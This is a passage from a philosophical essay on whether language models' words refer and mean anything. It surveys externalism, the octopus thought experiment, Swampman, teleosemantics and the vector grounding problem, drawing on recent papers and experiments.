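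One reply is that the relation among the pebbles is just a list of pairs, whereas a scientific hypothesis concerns relations that are laws of nature. Yudell (2010), in *Melia and Saatsi on structural realism*, examines a version of this reply that adds "it is physically necessary that" to the theory. He argues that it works only by restricting which relations count, a solution its supporters had rejected. Chalmers's pure thinker can make the restriction if it already has the concept of a law. Chalmers says it is hard to tell a Twin Earth story about such concepts, which suggests that duplicates would share them. But this does not explain how an isolated mind acquires the concept. Perhaps it could start from the experience of one of its thoughts leading to another.

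*Newman's Objection is Dead; Long Live Newman's Objection!* distinguishes two readings of structural knowledge. On the first, we know only that some relations or other have a certain pattern, which amounts to little more than knowing how many objects there are. On the second, we know the pattern of particular relations. That is a good deal to know, and a structuralist can be content with it, even though it leaves open which objects stand in those relations. But the second reading helps a pure thinker only if something has already connected its thoughts to those relations.

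Another reply appeals to use. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, accepts that matching patterns are easy to find, and describes a common requirement that a system exploit the match to succeed at some task. A rat's internal map is about its maze because the rat finds food only to the extent that the two correspond. By this standard, a pure thinker's thoughts are not about pebbles, but they may not be about anything else outside it either, since it has no tasks in the world to succeed at.

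Experiments also provide evidence that real patterns can be distinctive. In *It's a (Blind) Match! Towards Vision-Language Correspondence without Parallel Data*, Schnaus, Araslanov and Cremers (2025) tried to pair separate vision and language models' representations of the same categories without any labelled examples. They used only distances within each model, where "cat" is closer to "dog" than to "airplane", for example. Ten categories can be paired in about 3.6 million ways. In many problems across 33 vision models and 27 language models, they recovered far more correct pairs than chance would give. In 2023, every such method tested in *Do Vision and Language Models Share Concepts?* had failed.

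Accuracy still varied greatly with the choice of categories, and Schnaus and colleagues developed a way to pick sets likely to work. Their result makes it less likely that a rich body of thought about animals would fit vehicles equally well. It doesn't answer Newman's objection, because the researchers had already chosen both sets of categories and decided to compare them by similarity.

### How far mathematics escapes

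Even elementary logic allows more than one reading, although mathematics should be a pure thinker's best subject. Piantadosi and Hill say that a symbol AND means "and" only if it combines with TRUE and FALSE in the right way, giving TRUE only when both inputs are TRUE. But we can also read TRUE as "false", FALSE as "true" and AND as "or". The rule then becomes that an "or" statement is false only when both its parts are false, which is also correct. If we also read OR as "and" and leave NOT unchanged, all the rules still hold.

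Someone could read a thinker's list of accepted truths as a list of rejected falsehoods, with "and" and "or" exchanged throughout. People settle which reading is right by asserting and acting on what they take to be true. A pure thinker can make judgements but cannot act on the world. If it is conscious, as Chalmers supposes, accepting a statement may feel different to it from rejecting one. Without such a difference, both readings would remain possible.

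Reinterpretation matters less for arithmetic. If the even numbers 0, 2, 4 and so on stand in for 0, 1, 2 and so on, and we reinterpret addition and multiplication to match, every theorem of arithmetic remains true. A passenger needs to know whether a theory is about trains or presidents, but a number theorist can ignore which objects play the part of the numbers, as long as they form the right pattern. Even the right pattern is hard to guarantee, because the usual axioms of arithmetic, in their simplest logical form, also fit patterns with extra "numbers" beyond all the ordinary ones. According to *Structure and Categoricity* (2015), Charles Parsons holds that we can answer such questions about our own language only by "acquiescence in our mother tongue". An isolated thinker would have to rely on a language that no one else speaks.

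Most mathematicians do share a language, so Burge's argument from deference applies to them. Some mathematicians count zero as a natural number and others don't. Imagine two students who are exact duplicates and have only ever worked with positive examples. Each defers to her own community about "natural number", and only one community includes zero. Both say that no three natural numbers satisfy the equation

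$$a^n + b^n = c^n$$

when n is at least 3. The student whose community excludes zero has stated Fermat's Last Theorem, which is true. The other has said something false, because three zeros satisfy the equation. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, gives this same misstatement as a warning to people who use Lean, a computer language for writing and checking proofs. Lean's natural numbers include zero.

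Chalmers allows that deference could fix what someone means even by "two". But he thinks a thinker who deferred to nobody could still judge that two and two make four. The example of the students does not count against this, because a student who decided to exclude zero without deferring to anyone would mean the same in either community.

In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had produced with the company's language model Claude. The hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859, concerns where a certain function equals zero and has consequences for how the primes are distributed. The proof was released as 17 million lines of Lean, and the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes how volunteers confirmed it within a day. Dozens of people compiled the code and got the same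 raw proof, which several independent checking programs, written in different programming languages, then accepted. The programs needed no contact with mathematicians or the rest of the world to establish that the conclusion follows, and they would have given the same verdict on Twin Earth.

A proof can be valid without its conclusion being the Riemann hypothesis. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* notes that it is easy to write some other statement and name it "TheRiemannHypothesis". Experts in number theory had therefore checked beforehand that the statement in Mathlib, Lean's mathematical library, matches what mathematicians mean by the name. Two programs confirmed that Alpöge had proved exactly that statement. An externalist can say that the experts were tying the formula to a community's usage. An internalist can answer that the formula already had its content from the definitions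 it is built on, and that the experts only found the English name for it. The episode is compatible with both views, but it shows that a proof's validity does not determine what its words mean.

Internal relations can still be good evidence of meaning. In Xena, Buzzard discusses a 2026 computer proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups. The theorem's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard had met no one who claimed to have checked all the important ones. He writes that the best evidence that they are correct is that the theorem can be proved from them. With a wrong definition, the proof would probably have failed.

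Checking a proof is also not the same as understanding it. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, reports that written versions of Alpöge's proof ran to more than 250,000 pages, and that the checks do not explain its ideas. So a pure thinker that only followed valid rules would not have shown that it understood mathematics. It would also need abilities such as explaining why a proof works and seeing where else its method applies.

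### Whether sensory training improves thinking

Senses might improve thinking even if thinking does not require them. In the published version of his 2023 address, Chalmers found surprisingly little sign of this in language models. OpenAI had tested a text-only version of GPT-4 and a multimodal version, which also processes images, and the two usually scored about the same on law exams and similar tests. He predicted that a powerful enough text model would match a multimodal one on written questions if it received all the information in the images as text.

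Later work has looked inside the models. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*, studied ten multimodal models on problems that contained no images. In each model they looked for a direction in its internal states that separates text from images, usually by subtracting the average state for one from the average for the other. They then removed that direction while the model worked:

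$$h \leftarrow h - (h \cdot v)\,v$$

Here h is an internal state and v is the direction, with length one. Removing v from the model Chameleon-7B lowered its accuracy at following written directions by 27.6 percentage points and raised its accuracy on true-or-false logic by 5.6. Removing v from LLaMA-7B, a comparable model trained only on text, lowered its accuracy at following written directions by only 2.0 points. So Chameleon relied on something from its visual training even when it was given no images.

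This pattern fits Chalmers's division of concepts fairly well, since logic was unharmed and space was the case he found difficult. But text alone seems to produce some of the same structure. Zhang and colleagues took a direction from a multimodal Qwen model and removed it from Qwen2.5-7B, a text-only relative. Performance fell 18.5 points more on spatial tasks than on logic tasks. The Chameleon experiment also shows only what a finished model relies on. If Chameleon had been trained without images, it might have followed directions just as well using some other part of its internal states.

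Other studies find that training on text improves performance with images and sound. In *Text-Centric Post-Training for Omni-Modal Reasoning* (2026), researchers further trained a model that already handled text, images and audio. Text-only reasoning exercises raised its average reasoning score across these formats by 2.02 points more than a full course of audio-visual training did, but made its perception worse. *Pushing on Multilingual Reasoning Models with Language-Mixed Chain-of-Thought* (2025) reports a similar gain on visual problems that need reasoning, but little or none on simple factual questions about pictures. *What MLLMs Learn about When they Learn about Multimodal Reasoning* (2025) finds that when a model has already had good reasoning training in text, further multimodal training mainly improves its perception.

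On this evidence, images help models perceive and change how some of them reason about space, but there is little sign that images improve reasoning in general. None of the models is strictly a thinker without senses, however, because even LLaMA learned from text by people who can see, and much of that text describes what they saw.

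## A language model trained only on text

A language model trained only on text has processed many descriptions of coconuts but has never encountered one. Unlike a pure thinker, it has an indirect link to coconuts through the people who wrote the descriptions. In 2020 the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that such a model could not learn what "coconut" means, however much text it processed. Most leading models now train on images too, but the text-only case isolates the question of what words alone can provide.

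### The octopus

Bender and Koller imagine two English speakers, stranded on separate islands, who exchange messages through an underwater telegraph cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands and knows no English at first, but it is very good at finding statistical patterns and learns to predict how one islander will reply to the other. It then cuts the cable and replies in that islander's place. The other islander does not notice while the conversation is routine, but is then attacked by a bear and, having only a few sticks, asks how to make a weapon from them. The octopus cannot help, because it has no idea what bears or sticks are.

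Bender and Koller use the story to illustrate their claim that a system trained only on form cannot learn meaning. They define form as the observable part of language, such as marks on a page, and meaning as the relation between forms and what speakers use them to communicate, which usually concerns things outside language. They argue that the system cannot learn this relation because it receives only one side of it. They don't claim that machines can never understand language, and their argument does not cover a system that also receives pictures.

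The bear example adds little to the argument. A current language model readily suggests ways to fend off a bear with sticks because its training text contains much advice about bears, whereas the octopus had only two people's messages. Bender and Koller could reply that recombining other people's advice is not understanding. That may be right, but then their argument rests entirely on their claim about form and meaning.

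### Luke, the ants and Peano

Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, ask the narrower question of whether a model's words refer to things, even if the model has not learned what those things are. Sceptics say that training text is only form and that form does not determine reference. Mandelkern and Linzen answer that the words in the text also have histories that connect them to things.

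Mandelkern and Linzen imagine a student, Luke, who has read a one-sentence article about the Italian mathematician Giuseppe Peano. It says that Peano proved in 1931 that arithmetic is incomplete, but Kurt Gödel proved this. When Luke texts the sentence to a friend, he says something false about Peano. So his word "Peano" refers to Peano, even though his only substantial belief about the man is true of Gödel. If ants left a trail that spelled the same sentence, the trail would not be about anyone. Luke differs from the ants because he has joined a community whose use of the name goes back to Peano. If a model trained on the same article and output the same sentence, they think its word would also refer to Peano, provided the model belonged to that community. They find this plausible but do not claim to have proved it.

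They also imagine Izzy, who has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber. His only contact with the world is a screen that displays text and sends messages in response to his brainwaves. He learns to correspond competently, and most people would accept that he refers to Peano when he writes the name. Izzy shows that someone can refer to things without having perceived anything but text. But he also has wishes, such as to get out of the chamber, and a sceptic can say that a model's words fail to refer because the model has no wishes.

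In *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?*, Koch avoids this problem by assuming that models have no mental states. He thinks Kripke wanted to ensure continuity when he required speakers to intend to keep a name's reference. Once speakers have learned a name, they mostly use it automatically, and they still refer unless they decide to use it differently. So something has to ensure continuity only when a speaker first borrows a name. Koch argues that training does this in a model by making it use words as they are used in its training text. He extends the argument to words such as "gold" and "tiger", which communities introduce with samples and then pass on like names, and to words for social kinds such as "money".

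The name "Peano" would reach a model's output by a route that began in 1858, when an Italian couple had a son and named him Giuseppe. Relatives, students and other mathematicians used his full name, and some wrote it down. Authors who had never met him learned the name from those writings and used it in textbooks, and eventually someone put an article about him on the web. A company copied the article into a training set. Software cut the text into tokens, which are short strings of characters, and replaced each token with a number. "Peano" might have become two tokens, "Pe" and "ano". During training the model repeatedly predicted the next token, and an algorithm adjusted the model's internal settings to make the actual next token more probable. When a user later asks who proposed the standard axioms of arithmetic, the model outputs two numbers, and software turns them back into "Peano".

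Nobody disputes that a causal chain connects the baby to the model's output. Everyone who passed the name on, up to the web article, meant to keep using it for the same man, but nobody means anything by it between the article and the user's screen. The dispute is about whether the name on the screen still refers to him.

### Whether history is enough

Ostertag argues in *Language Models and Externalism* that a word's history does not settle its reference, even for people. The history of "water" can explain why the word refers to H2O on Earth and not to XYZ, since only H2O figures in that history. But it cannot explain why "water" refers to H2O and not to oxygen, because every sample of water that anyone has ever pointed to also contained oxygen.

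Ostertag considers whether deferring to chemists would help, since they do not call pure oxygen "water". But even chemists use the word differently on different occasions. A chemist will accept ordinary water for a warm water bath but may not for an experiment that is sensitive to isotopes. To defer to the right uses, speakers would seem to need the kinds of beliefs and abilities that Mandelkern and Linzen hoped to do without.

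This is a serious problem for a theory of how a community first attaches a word to a thing, but less so for a theory of how later speakers borrow the word. "Water" came to refer to the liquid long before anyone trained a model, perhaps because people were thinking of it as a liquid. Luke does not have to single out Peano again to borrow his name, and a model might be able to borrow "water" in the same way. Ostertag accepts that a model's words could in principle refer if models could have the right intentions, or if reference did not require deference, but he has doubts about both.

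### Whether someone has to intend it

In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Anandi Hattiangadi and Anders Schoubye defend the need for intentions with an example. Sita sees something stuck in a window, takes it for a flying mammal and says "a bat is stuck in the window". Everyone else can see that it is a baseball bat and assumes she means the sports equipment. Hattiangadi and Schoubye judge that what she said is false, which suggests that her intention determined which kind of bat her word referred to. They extend this to language in general, arguing that the same marks could belong to countless possible languages, so something about the speaker has to determine which conventions apply.

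Hattiangadi and Schoubye do not require Luke to think about deference. It is enough that he acquired a concept of Peano from the article and that this concept explains why he later uses the name. They deny that models have even implicit intentions of this kind. Tokens often don't match words, and "bat" gets the same numerical code whether it means an animal or a piece of equipment. Networks of the same design can also be trained on proteins or brain scans, so they doubt that anything in a language model represents its data as language.

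Their point about "bat" is true only of the first stage of processing. Language models then combine each token's code with information from the surrounding tokens, so the internal state for "bat" in a sentence about caves differs from the one in a sentence about cricket. Such a state could explain why the model then writes about animals, much as Luke's concept explains his text message. This does not show that the state is a concept of an animal, and the explanation would not apply if the model output Sita's sentence with no context.

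Hattiangadi and Schoubye raise a similar worry about shared names in reply to Cappelen and Dever, who propose that a name refers to the main source of the information a system associates with it. If most of a model's information about "Muhammad" came from a famous boxer, the model might refer to the boxer when it told another Muhammad his credit score. Green, in *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning*, thinks such names are simply ambiguous. "Aristotle" can refer to the philosopher or to a shipping magnate, and the rest of the sentence usually makes clear which one is meant, for both models and people.

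Green also rejects Koch's claim that training can replace an intention. Koch says that models apply words in just the same way as the people who wrote their training texts. But a writer who called a beach ball red may have been describing what she saw, and other writers were apologising or giving warnings. Koch could answer that a model only has to keep each name attached to the same thing. Green allows that this weaker claim might be enough, but he prefers a different argument.

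Green's argument uses J. L. Austin's notion of a phatic act, in which someone utters words as belonging to a vocabulary and conforming to a grammar. Green can say "Mbwa anabweka", which is Swahili for "the dog barks", without knowing what it means. As long as he is sensitive to its grammar, his words keep their Swahili meaning, and he may even say something true. Dust that settled in the shape of the same letters would not form words. Since language models are very sensitive to grammar, Green concludes that they produce real words with their usual meanings. Unlike Koch's argument, Green's also covers words such as "not" and "every". But grammar does not determine what the usual meanings are. A sentence about water has the same grammar on Twin Earth, so Green still needs the history of the vocabulary to explain which liquid it is about.

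*Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* argues that ChatGPT's sentences are true or false because its designers intended it to give true and relevant answers. Similarly, a thermostat's reading of 70.3 degrees can be true although the thermostat intends nothing. The essay also describes a father and son, both named Samuel, who share an email account. An automatic message from the bank to "Samuel" refers to one of them, although nobody at the bank had either in mind. The essay denies that training continues Kripke's chain, because training uses web posts only as data about word sequences, much as someone could count how often "and" occurs in Kant's books without caring what Kant meant.

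The bank's message refers to the father because he once filled in a form and the bank's computer kept his details, so the designers' general intention is not enough on its own. The training text is the obvious candidate for a similar link between ChatGPT's "Peano" and one particular man. The designers' intentions may explain why the output counts as a statement, but the name still needs some link to the man through other people's words. The essay partly concedes this by accepting that a model's outputs have meaning only because people wrote its training text intentionally.

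### An internalist reply

In *On the referential capacity of language models*, Baggio and Murphy want to be able to call a model wrong if it outputs "Peano taught in Bologna". They agree that the externalist account suits names and words like "water", but think it fits few others. The history of "democracy" does not lead back to an object someone could have pointed to. "Here" refers to the speaker's location, and a model has no suitable location.

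Their deeper objection is that words do not refer at all. People refer to things by means of their internal models of the world. Suppose that John and James are chasing each other, John athletically but without skill, and James skilfully but unathletically. Both descriptions could be accurate, but no single event can be both skilful and unskilful. Baggio and Murphy take this to show that the descriptions reflect how people conceive of the event more than the event itself. (One could also say that there were two chases, one by each man.)

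They suggest that a model's output can be about Peano even if neither the model nor its words can refer to him, because the output is about whatever it would be about if a person had produced it. This lets people check the output for errors, but it is very permissive. It implies that the ants' trail is also about Peano, since the trail would be about him if a person had written it.

Baggio and Murphy mention a model trained only on ant trails that happen to spell English sentences. Suppose the trails matched Wikipedia letter for letter, and a second model, trained on Wikipedia in the same way, ended up with the same internal settings. On the externalist account, only the Wikipedia model's "Peano" would refer to Peano, because no history connects the ants to him. On Baggio and Murphy's proposal, both models' outputs would be about him. Anyone who thinks the ant-trained model's output is about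 nobody has a reason to prefer the externalist account.

### Names that are not in the training text

So far the dispute has concerned words that models got from people. Lederman and Mahowald, in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, ask what happens when a model makes up a name. They start from the view that models, like photocopiers, pass on what people have written and have no beliefs or intentions of their own. "Shakespeare" on a photocopy refers to the poet because the copy has a causal link to the original, even if the wind blew the page into the machine.

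Lederman and Mahowald also consider a program that picks single words at random from its training text. Each word still refers, as a photocopied word does, but if the words happen to form a sentence, the sentence means nothing. Language models, by contrast, reliably produce intelligible text when trained on intelligible text and would produce gibberish if trained on gibberish. Lederman and Mahowald argue that a model's new sentences can therefore inherit meaning as wholes.

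Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that models respond only to statistics. They imagine a community whose language has English grammar but completely different meanings. If its texts had the same statistics as ours, a model trained on our texts and a model trained on theirs would be identical. An externalist can accept this and say that the second model's words have that community's meanings, just as Twin Oscar's "water" refers to XYZ.

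New names are harder to explain by inheritance. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to choose a real historical figure, invent a name for that person and describe their life. It wrote about "Marion Starlight", who played a critical part in the French Revolution, served on the Committee of Public Safety, became increasingly paranoid and died in the Thermidorian Reaction. The name seems to refer to Robespierre, but no training text called him that. In their second example, a model draws a picture out of keyboard characters, then names and discusses its parts, which did not exist until the model drew them.

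Lederman and Mahowald consider four ways in which people's intentions might supply the reference.

- People give models feedback in a later stage of training. But models that have not had this feedback can probably do the task too.
- Designers may intend the output to be meaningful. But one team might build a model as a chatbot while another builds the same model only to measure how probable sentences are, and it would be odd if only the chatbot's new names referred.
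- The user may intend the new name to refer to whomever the story describes. But a random process could have produced the same prompt.
- Readers may give the name its reference when they interpret it. But if a frog's croak sounded like "rain" and reliably came before rain, readers could learn from it too, and the frog would not be speaking English.

The simplest explanation would be that the model intends the name to refer to Robespierre. Lederman and Mahowald point out that interpretationists can accept this. Interpretationism is the view that a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if supposing that it does explains its behaviour well. The explanation has to be easy to use and make accurate predictions in many situations. On this view, an intention does not require consciousness. Lederman and Mahowald do not argue that interpretationism is true, but if it is, models may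 have the intentions that Hattiangadi and Schoubye say they lack.

Kripke's account, on which a speaker can introduce a name with a description, suggests another explanation. Koch thinks a model could do this and its users could then adopt the name. But much of what GPT-4 wrote also fits Louis Antoine de Saint-Just, who sat on the same committee as Robespierre and was guillotined on the same day. If "Marion Starlight" definitely refers to Robespierre, something besides the description must make it so. It could be an internal state, already linked to Robespierre's name, that guided the story. Without such a state, there may be no fact about which man the name refers to.

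The picture is an easier case in one respect, because its parts are made of text, which even a text-only model can deal with directly. The model doesn't need other speakers to connect it to those parts, though it may still need an intention to name them.

### Five positions

In *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, Søgaard (2025) sorts the participants in this debate into five positions. He distinguishes inferential semantics, which concerns relations between pieces of text, from referential semantics, which concerns relations between text and the world.

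1. Models have only syntax. Søgaard places Searle here, along with Bender and Koller.
2. Models have inferential but not referential semantics. He places Piantadosi and Hill here, as well as Baggio and Murphy.
3. Models have both, and their words refer because their internal states have a structure that matches the world. Søgaard defended this view in earlier work.
4. Models have both, and their words refer because of links through other speakers. Mandelkern and Linzen, Koch, Lederman and Mahowald, and Cappelen and Dever belong here.
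5. Only chatbots have referential semantics, because they learn from human feedback. Patrick Butlin holds this view, as do Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye are closest to the first position, and Ostertag has not committed himself to any. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* resembles the fourth because Søgaard counts developers among the external causes of reference, but the essay replaces the link through speakers with the designers' purpose. Green relies on grammar and convention, so his view does not fit any of the positions well.

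Søgaard finds the first position hard to maintain because models are too small to memorise all their training text, so they often have to work out a missing word from its relations to others. He prefers the third position to the second because researchers have built bilingual dictionaries without example translations, by matching the patterns of distances between words in each language. He thinks this would be impossible if models had learned only syntax or inference. But the method matches one set of representations with another, and Søgaard calls the result only weak reference.

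Søgaard objects that the fifth position has an absurd consequence. Suppose a model already converses so well that training on human feedback changes nothing in it, so the versions before and after are identical. If people share copies of both online, the position implies that only copies of the second version will understand language.

Søgaard thinks the fourth position makes understanding too easy to achieve. Suppose two models were trained on a sentence in which Benny slams a door, and both complete it correctly. One relies on the connection between "slam" and "door", and the other on an accidental connection between "Benny" and "door". The first seems to understand more, but both have the same causal link to the text. Søgaard therefore proposes a sixth position, on which internal structure and external links both contribute to understanding. A model's grasp of colour words might depend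 mainly on its internal structure, and its use of names mainly on links through other speakers.

Both objections treat reference as if it were a kind of understanding. It is hard to believe that identical copies could differ in their ability to explain or infer, but much easier to believe that their words might refer to different things, since Oscar's and Twin Oscar's do. Similarly, Mandelkern and Linzen can accept that both models' words refer to doors and that only one model has learned anything useful about slamming them.

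### Elms and beeches

Putnam could not tell an elm from a beech, but his word "elm" still referred to elms. Mandelkern and Linzen point out that someone like him who pointed at an elm and said "this is a beech" would be saying something false. He could also ask a nursery for an elm and get the right tree, though he could not explain how it differs from a beech. Because his word refers to elms, he can make mistakes about them and benefit from what other people know, even without knowing it himself.

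A text-only model borrows the word "elm" much as Putnam does, if it can borrow words at all, but it can do different things with it. It can explain that elm leaves are usually lopsided at the base and have toothed edges, while beeches have smooth grey bark. If a user describes a leaf in enough detail, it can often name the tree. It could not find an elm in a wood, because it cannot see, but Putnam could use its description to find one, so the model does have real information about elms.

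Borrowed reference does not explain these differences in ability. If Lederman and Mahowald are right, the program that picks words at random also produces the word "elm" with its usual reference, yet it understands nothing. The language model understands more than this program because of what goes on inside the model. Its link to elms, through the people who wrote about them, makes its statements true or false of elms. The octopus's "coconut" is likewise linked to coconuts through the islanders. So the externalist reply to Bender and Koller can succeed as an account of reference without showing that a model has learned what its words mean.

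Greenberg's responsibility view requires only that a thinker be answerable to a concept's standard. Putnam accepts the standard for "elm" when he lets a botanist correct him about a tree. It is less clear that a text-only model is answerable to the same standard. Training to predict text corrects the model when it departs from what people wrote, even if what they wrote about elms was false.

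## Swampman and the trained network

A text-only model is linked to elms through its past, by the people whose writing it learned from. In his best-known thought experiment, Donald Davidson considers what happens to a thinker who has no such past but is otherwise normal.

Davidson introduced Swampman in his essay "Knowing One's Own Mind" (1987) as an alternative to Twin Earth. In the story, Davidson is standing in a swamp when lightning strikes a dead tree nearby. His body breaks down into its elements and, by coincidence, the tree turns into an exact physical replica of him, made of different molecules. The replica, Swampman, leaves the swamp, appears to greet Davidson's friends in English, moves into his house and seems to write philosophy articles, and nobody can tell the difference.

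Davidson denies that Swampman recognises the friends or remembers the house, because Swampman has never encountered them before. Swampman also doesn't mean what Davidson meant by "house", because he didn't learn the sound in a setting that could give it that meaning, or any meaning. Davidson therefore doesn't see how Swampman can mean anything or have any thoughts. He adds in a footnote that a creature made by accident or by design could think, and that Swampman just needs time to acquire a causal history.

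This goes much further than Twin Earth. Twin Oscar has thoughts about a different liquid, but Swampman has no thoughts at all. He is walking on real ground and looking at real houses, but he has had no past contact with anything, whereas even the lifelong vat brain had interacted with its computer.

Davidson's claim that nobody can remember a house he has never seen is uncontroversial. But people with false memories still have thoughts, so Swampman's failure to remember does not show that he fails to think. Davidson also says that duplicates can differ in their thoughts just as they can differ in whether they are grandfathers or sunburned. This comparison explains how a difference in history could affect thought, but not why it should remove thought altogether.

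Ernie Lepore and Kirk Ludwig have argued that the verdict also fits badly with Davidson's own theory of meaning. *Why ‘Swampman’ would not even get as far as thinking it was Davidson* sets out their objection. According to Davidson, an interpreter can work out what a stranger means by matching the sentences the stranger accepts with the circumstances in which he accepts them, on the assumption that he is mostly right. In the essay printed just before the Swampman story, Davidson says that such a speaker's "past social situation is irrelevant". An interpreter who met Swampman would soon conclude that "house" meant house. Davidson could reply that this takes time, and that Swampman acquires a history meanwhile. But the interpreter would seem to be finding out what Swampman's words had meant all along.

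### Functions and mistakes

Teleosemantic theories give a more systematic reason for denying that Swampman has thoughts. In the 1980s, Ruth Millikan and Fred Dretske developed theories of this kind, in which a state's content comes from the function it acquired through selection or learning. Hearts pump blood and make a thumping noise, but only pumping is their function, because past hearts helped animals survive by pumping. Similarly, evolution favoured certain neurons in the visual system because their firing carried information about edges. Carrying that information is their function, so a neuron that fires when there is no edge misrepresents the scene.

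Functions are useful here because information alone cannot explain mistakes. On Dretske's definition, a state carries the information that a fly is present only if, given the state, a fly is certain to be present, so such a state is never wrong. Williams, following the philosopher Nicholas Shea, says that frogs kept the habit of snapping at small black flying things because those things were usually flies, or at least food. A frog that catches a pellet has therefore failed, even though it did what frogs always do. Theorists disagree about what such states represent. Karen Neander held that the similar states in toads represent small, dark, moving objects, in which case a toad that snaps at a pellet has not misperceived anything.

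Swampman has no ancestors and has learned nothing, so although his heart pumps blood, pumping is not its function, and none of his brain states has the function of carrying information. If he seems to see an edge where there is none, nothing in him has gone wrong. On Shea's account, though, he could begin to acquire functions with his first meals, because functions can come from learning from feedback and from a behaviour's contribution to keeping an individual organism alive.

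Many philosophers think this result refutes the theories. Suppose clouds gather on Swampman's first afternoon and he picks up Davidson's umbrella. The obvious explanation is that he thinks it will rain. The same explanation would have been correct for Davidson the day before, and Swampman's brain works exactly the same way. A teleosemanticist can answer that the brain state moves the arm in both men, but only Davidson's state could be mistaken. That is hard to accept if the sky then clears and Swampman puts the umbrella back and says he was wrong. It is also odd to say that he understands nothing when he could teach Davidson's seminar.

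Defenders often reply that they are describing what representation actually is, and that Swampman's states may only look like thoughts, as XYZ only looks like water. This is a fair answer if there are good independent reasons to identify content with function. Their view still conflicts with the intuition that Swampman has thoughts, though perhaps this matters little, since such a case will never occur.

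### The vector grounding problem

A language model stores what it has learned in its weights, the numbers that determine how strongly its parts affect one another. As it processes text, it also produces activations, which are temporary lists of numbers, or vectors. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) ask whether any of these numbers are about things outside language, regardless of what human readers take them to mean. They adapt the question from Harnad's worry about the Chinese dictionary.

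They distinguish five things people call grounding. A word can be linked within one mind to images and movements, to other words, or to a store of facts, and two speakers can settle on a shared use of it. Only the fifth, referential grounding, connects a representation to the thing it represents. To separate this from the link to images and movements, they imagine a model that learns to predict recordings of everything people see, hear and do. It would connect "football" with the look of a pitch and the feel of a kick, but it would still have only records of other people's dealings with footballs. Cojocariu's *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'* (2026) argues that the problem remains unsolved but agrees that referential grounding is the relevant kind.

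The journal version, *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026), takes two conditions for referential grounding from teleosemantics.

1. The system's states stand in suitable causal and informational relations to the world.
2. A history of selection has given those states the function of carrying that information.

Coelho Mollo and Millière think that text-trained models meet the first condition through the people who wrote the text. Most of us have never been near enriched uranium either, and we can still think about it. One difficulty, Williams points out, is that the word "coconut" is a poor sign that a coconut is nearby, because people also write about absent, future and imaginary coconuts. Coelho Mollo and Millière rely on broader patterns. For example, stories tend to mention events in the order they happened, and words for closely related things tend to occur close together.

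Their main argument for the second condition concerns training on feedback, which usually follows pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. In a common method, people compare pairs of answers, typically looking for helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty, and developers use their choices to train a second network that scores answers. Those scores guide further changes to the language model's weights. If an internal state survives this process because it helps the model give true answers about uranium, it has the function of carrying information about uranium. It can have that function even if the model sometimes gives false answers about uranium, just as a frog's internal state can be about flies even though the frog sometimes catches a pellet.

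Jumbly Grindrod objects that feedback is a fairly marginal part of training and does not explain why models are so capable, so it would be odd if feedback made the difference between having content and having none. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that how capable a system is and whether its states have content are separate questions, since simple animals have states with content and a very complex system might have none.

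A harder problem for them resembles the dispute about frogs and toads. People reward answers they believe are true. If they all share a misconception about elms, feedback will favour the states that lead the model to repeat it. One could then say that those states have the function of tracking what people find convincing, and that their connection to elms is a side effect. How serious this problem is depends on how carefully someone checked the answers. Coelho Mollo and Millière accordingly limit their claim to subjects on which the feedback emphasised accuracy.

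Coelho Mollo and Millière are more tentative about pretraining, which rewards a model only for predicting the next token. They argue that there are many more ways to describe situations than there are situations, so a model can save capacity by keeping track of the situation and predicting the words from that, instead of memorising the descriptions. Its states would then carry information about the world for the sake of predicting text, much as hearts pump blood for the sake of survival. They expect this only in limited areas, such as board games with strict rules.

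Williams is more sceptical about pretraining. Suppose Poland moves its capital to Kraków and hardly anyone hears about it. A model that still outputs "Warsaw" fails if its task is to name the capital, but succeeds if its task is to predict what people write. Pretraining sets the second task, because it never penalises a likely continuation for being false. Yet Williams allows that a model might keep track of the real capitals as a step towards predicting text. To imitate someone who is bad at geography, for instance, it might start from the right answer and change it. So whether pretraining produces internal states that track the real capitals depends on how particular models make their predictions.

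On this account, cameras and bodies are neither necessary nor sufficient for grounding. CLIP learned only to match images with captions, and Coelho Mollo and Millière doubt that its states have any function beyond that. In SayCan, a language model divides a request into steps for a robot to carry out. Engineers did not adjust the language model according to whether the steps worked, so the robot adds nothing to what the model's states are about. In a 2026 blog post about the paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière contrast SayCan with newer robot models, such as Google's Gemini Robotics, whose training selects states that help the robot act successfully.

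Neither the paper nor the post claims that a grounded model understands anything, and that caution is sensible. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), also argue that training is enough like natural selection for teleosemantic purposes, even though training changes weights in a chosen direction rather than at random. But they concede that a robot vacuum cleaner may partly meet some of the usual conditions for representation.

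### Harnad's reply

Harnad answered the paper's abstract in a blog post, *Vector Grounding?*. He accepts that words can be grounded indirectly, since most of the words people know are grounded through other words. He and his colleagues found that about 1,000 words would be enough to define all the rest in a dictionary. But he argues that the speaker must be able to recognise and handle the things those 1,000 words refer to, because otherwise the definitions are circular, as in the Chinese dictionary.

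Someone suggested to Harnad that a language model is like a blind person who learns about colour from people who can see. He replied that blind people, including Helen Keller, who was also deaf, understand such descriptions because they have grounded enough other words in their own experience. A text-only model has no words grounded in experience. The relevant connection between the word "apple" and apples is the ability to pick one out and do something with it, and no amount of feedback on its sentences gives a model that ability.

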